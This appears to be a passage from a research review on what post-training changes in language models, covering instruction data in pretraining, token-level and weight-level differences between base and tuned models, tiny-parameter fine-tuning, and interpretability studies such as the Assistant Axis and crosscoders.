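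Training on the smaller set also gave slightly better results on everyday requests. Luo and colleagues picked 376 requests that a historical model could plausibly answer and had GPT-4o-mini compare TypewriterLM's responses with those of GPT-1900, a 3.29B model fine-tuned on responses written by a modern model. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time after training on 1,030 examples and 42.0% after training on 287,860. Modern responses evidently aren't essential for learning to answer, although TypewriterLM had the advantage of being more than twice GPT-1900's size.

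These models are much worse at following exact constraints. On 263 IFEval prompts suitable for historical models, talkie met 22.6% of the individual constraints and GPT-1900 met 15.4%. Neither TypewriterLM version differed significantly from GPT-1900. After all its post-training, talkie scored within the range of about 10 to 25 that Zeng and colleagues found for modern base models before any reinforcement learning, though they used the full test. It also scored below the 26.6% that Olmo 3 7B reached from random weights after training on IFEval's constraints.

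That doesn't show old text is a poor foundation for learning constraints. The kinds of DPO prompt that Levine and colleagues describe don't include exact constraints, and TypewriterLM's examples trained it to reproduce passages from books. Someone would have to train a historical model on constraints to find out.

Some later text did get into these models' training data. talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and parts of the Second World War, which is a serious problem for testing whether it can predict the future but probably matters much less for instruction following. On the relaxed standard, Luo and colleagues found that talkie and TypewriterLM showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of events after their cutoffs. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to later volumes of a mining report and a congressional journal that both began publication before 1913, and a model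 is unlikely to learn to be an assistant from either.

Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Fine-tuning the whole family on the same instructions would repeat the comparison by He and colleagues, but because the cutoffs all predate the web and span only 33 years, it would mostly test whether the date of the text matters by itself.

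### Instruction data before post-training

Developers now often train base models on kinds of data that the historical models lack, such as the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining and the synthetic data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. OLMo 2's midtraining mixture, on which Bansal and colleagues trained their model, contains FLAN and text from StackExchange.

According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of base training, 3.2 trillion in its later stages and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. If instruction data made up just 1.2% of those later stages, the base model would already have trained on as much instruction data as there was in all of post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, which had only 150 billion tokens of midtraining and long-context training, the share would have to be 30%.

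*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) isolates the effect of adding such data. The developers continued pretraining one checkpoint in two ways, for 50,000 steps each. One version used only natural text, with a higher share of books, papers and encyclopedias. The other was identical except that instructions made up 7% of its data. Adding the instructions raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 7 points, with comparable gains on tests of mathematics and code.

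The developers worry that undisclosed instruction data can make one base model look better than another, since 7 points is enough to reorder public leaderboards. The same problem affects comparisons of how well base models such as Qwen and Llama respond to reinforcement learning. However, the 7-point gain is in the base model's scores, and the comparison doesn't measure how quickly each version would learn from feedback.

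*FineInstructions* (2026) changes the whole corpus instead of 7% of it. It converts ordinary pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document, without using more tokens than the original document had. It then pretrains 1.8B-parameter models on either the original documents or the converted versions, using collections of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. Because both versions come from the same documents and have the same number of tokens, the comparison comes close to changing only the form of the text.

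With pairs of models like these, the missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because the compute-intensive pretraining is already done. Researchers could give both models in a pair the same SFT examples and preference pairs and test them every few updates. They would need to compare the two from the same score as well as from the same step, because a model pretrained on instructions will probably start higher, and its curve may look flatter simply because it has less left to learn. If the natural-text model catches up after a few hundred updates and the curves then coincide, the instruction data had mainly moved some of the SFT into pretraining. If it still learns more slowly from the same score, the instruction data changed how well the model learns from feedback.

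## What changes inside the model

Comparing a model before and after post-training takes far less compute than pretraining a second one, and it can show whether post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have compared output probabilities, weights and internal activations. Most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, or the effect of SFT or RLVR alone, so they are weaker evidence about RLHF itself than people often assume.

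### Which tokens change

In the paper that introduced the URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

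The tokens outside the top three were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". The facts were usually in the base model already. In one response, its top-ranked tokens included the answer, "Chihuahua", and the breed's weight and length. Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had SFT but no RLHF, differed from their base models on a similarly small share of tokens, and often on the same words, so RLHF isn't needed to produce this pattern.

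The method overstates the base model's ability to follow instructions, because the chat model has already written the response up to the token being tested. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the obvious continuation, so the method doesn't test whether the base model would answer on its own or list more questions.

The percentages also understate how much complete responses differ. A token ranked fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25%. If a 100-token response contains eight such tokens, the base model's chance of writing that response is at most one in 65,536, even if it always produces the other 92 tokens. The base model might still give a good answer in different words.

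*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the test on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. After SFT, the model's first choice matched the base model's at 78.9% of positions, and 5.5% of tokens were outside the base model's top three. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%. Some difference between the two methods is expected, since GRPO trains on the model's own responses.

### Small averages and decisive tokens

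A small average change can have a large effect if it falls on the right tokens. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, SimpleRL and DAPO. Probabilities barely changed at more than 98% of token positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO.

The team then let one model write a solution but had the other choose the token wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. They limited the number of these swaps and gradually raised the limit. The results below are for AIME 2024.

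| RLVR version | Base model alone | Base model with some of the trained model's tokens | Trained model alone | Trained model with some of the base model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8.2% | Over 25%, with 3.9% of tokens swapped | 25.5% | Under 8.3%, with 5% swapped |
| DAPO | 8.2% | Over 44%, with 7.8% swapped | 44.8% | Under 8.5%, with 10.1% swapped |

About 38 tokens per response from SimpleRL were enough to triple the base model's accuracy. This supports the steering interpretation, because the base model wrote more than 90% of each solution. Where the trained and base models differed most, over 80% of DAPO's first choices and over 90% of SimpleRL's were among the base model's top three. But the trained model had to run alongside the base model to determine where to intervene and which tokens to write, and it got that information from the feedback.

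Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes. Suppose a base model refuses 1% of harmful requests, the tuned model refuses all of them, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence on harmful requests is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But if only one request in a thousand is harmful, the average over all requests can be below 0.005 nats. Researchers therefore have to measure harmful requests separately.

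### How far into a response safety tuning reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the tuned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The per-token KL divergence between each model's tuned and base versions was much higher over the first few tokens of the answers than later on.

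Qi and colleagues think that training puts little pressure on a model to change its predictions later in a response. People rarely write examples that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word seldom produces harmful text for the reward model to penalize. Lin and colleagues found that the effect of tuning also declines over the course of a response when the requests are mostly ordinary, so tuning generally seems to change the first tokens most. Once a response has started as an answer or a refusal, the base model can often continue it.

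Training can change this depth, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version that suppressed unsafe text more strongly throughout the response. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, on the paper's scale.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of responses and examined the model's activations there. As responses got longer, these activations separated harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly. A small change in output probabilities late in a response therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer detects harm.

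### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT usually left 6% to 15%.

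| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO after SFT | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO after SFT | 95.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO on mathematics after SFT | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO on a base model | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary SFT | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO on responses unlike its own | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on a selection of its own responses | 91.2% |

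None of these runs is standard RLHF, though the DPO runs come closest.

The last two rows suggest that the source of the training text matters more than whether training uses rewards. SFT changed few weights when the model learned from its own responses, and DPO changed most of them when the responses were unfamiliar. The KL penalty and related restraints made little difference, since a GRPO run left 69.8% of weights unchanged with them and 68.8% without them.

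The number format also affects how many weights appear to change. Developers usually run models in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the stored value of a weight w doesn't change until the weight has moved by about |w|/256. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of GRPO, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights that accumulates these small movements. In a GRPO run reported in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the weights in the 32-bit copy stayed exactly the same after an update.

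*The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method suited to BF16 and still found far more after reinforcement learning (36% to 92% of weights) than after SFT (0.6% to 18.8%). But reinforcement learning also tends to use lower learning rates than SFT, so smaller steps may explain part of the difference.

A model can learn a lot even when few of its weights change. In Tülu 3 8B, 18.6% of the weights changed, which is about 1.5 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found that such changes were spread across nearly all layers and were almost full-rank, so a few directions couldn't summarise them. Just recording which of 8 billion weights changed could take up to about 5.5 billion bits, some 9,000 times the most information that InstructGPT's human rankings could contain. A run surely uses only a tiny part of that capacity, but the number of unchanged weights doesn't show how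 much.

### Training very few parameters

A better test limits in advance which weights training can change. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and estimated how strongly its output probabilities responded to a small change in each weight. They froze all but the weights with the strongest effect and trained the model on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. Training 0.1% of the weights, about 1.7 million, produced 85% of full training's gain on MATH-500, and training 5% produced 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights did much worse.

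Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It breaks each weight matrix W into its main directions, UΣVᵀ, and changes it to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where the P matrices are random and fixed, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole model may have just 13 of them.

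Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests.

| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training very few parameters can therefore change a model's behaviour a lot. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, so apart from choices such as the learning rate, everything the model gained from thousands of rewards had to fit in that space. This limit on the information that training could add is much stronger evidence for steering than a count of unchanged weights.

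In a separate run on GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with GRPO and to 83% with SFT. Some of that gain may come from answer format, since the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in the six-test comparison. The SFT result may also be confounded, because the model was imitating solutions it hadn't written.

Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama throughout, possibly because its pretraining contained similar problems. The starting model was already an assistant, so the result doesn't show that 208 bits could turn a base model into one. Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written adapter for Llama-2-7B, which changed no weights, is a better comparison for that question.

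### The Assistant Axis

For each token a model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for directions in these numbers that correspond to a trait or behaviour, then add one to the activations while the model is writing and see how the output changes.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three assistant models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged each model's activations over its responses as each character and over its normal responses. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the normal average and the average across characters. It closely matched the main way the characters' activations differed, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant's end and fantastical characters at the other.

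To see whether this structure existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues ran the assistant's responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main directions of variation were nearly identical to those in the assistant version. They then added the axis from assistant models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the axis added, the base models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and agreeable traits such as friendliness, and less often mentioned religious or spiritual purposes.

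The assistant's character seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model already represented. Lu and colleagues think post-training also added some associations, including being an AI. The experiment changed how base models described themselves, but it didn't test whether they became more likely to answer a request or meet a constraint. Because the assistant models had already completed post-training, the axis can't separate RLHF's contribution from SFT's.

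### Features that appear in the chat model

Other researchers have used crosscoders to look for concepts that exist only after tuning. A crosscoder is a small network that describes two models' activations with one shared dictionary of concepts, called features. Each feature has one direction for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to be new.

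Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that crosscoders can wrongly label features as chat-only. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the usual crosscoder labelled 3,176 features this way. Most were also present in the base model, but the training method had pushed their base directions to zero or described them with other features. A method that keeps only the most active features largely avoided the problem.

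Some chat-specific features remained. They activated on harmful requests, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for a summary or a particular length. About 40% of the chat-only features activated mainly on chat template tokens.

Minder and colleagues then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the dictionary captured. They took the base model's activations at a middle layer, replaced the part the dictionary could describe with the chat model's version, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Measured by KL divergence, this closed 59% of the gap to the real chat model over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. Using the chat model's activations only at template tokens also closed much of the gap, which suggests that tuning teaches the model to treat the template as a signal to behave like an assistant.

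The chat model supplied all the later layers, so this doesn't test what a base model can do by itself. Minder and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a chat-specific feature was newly learned or had existed before and now responded to different text. For example, a feature for requested length could mean that the model had learned to represent length limits, or only that it now applied an old concept to the user's request.

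### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate having an ability from using it at the right time. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, made it more likely to write that kind of sentence. The base model then worked on mathematics problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

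For four models trained by RLVR, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models' scores, though only 5% to 12% of tokens were steered. For four models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning, it closed 11%. The RLVR models evidently relied largely on kinds of reasoning their base models could already produce, while SFT taught methods harder to bring out of the base model.

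As in the token-swapping experiment, the trained model still chose when to intervene. The base model could already carry out most of the reasoning steps, and the feedback taught it when to use them, which is much less than a new set of reasoning skills. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a model before and after RLHF, where the equivalent skill might be recognising when to stop, refuse or ask what the user meant.
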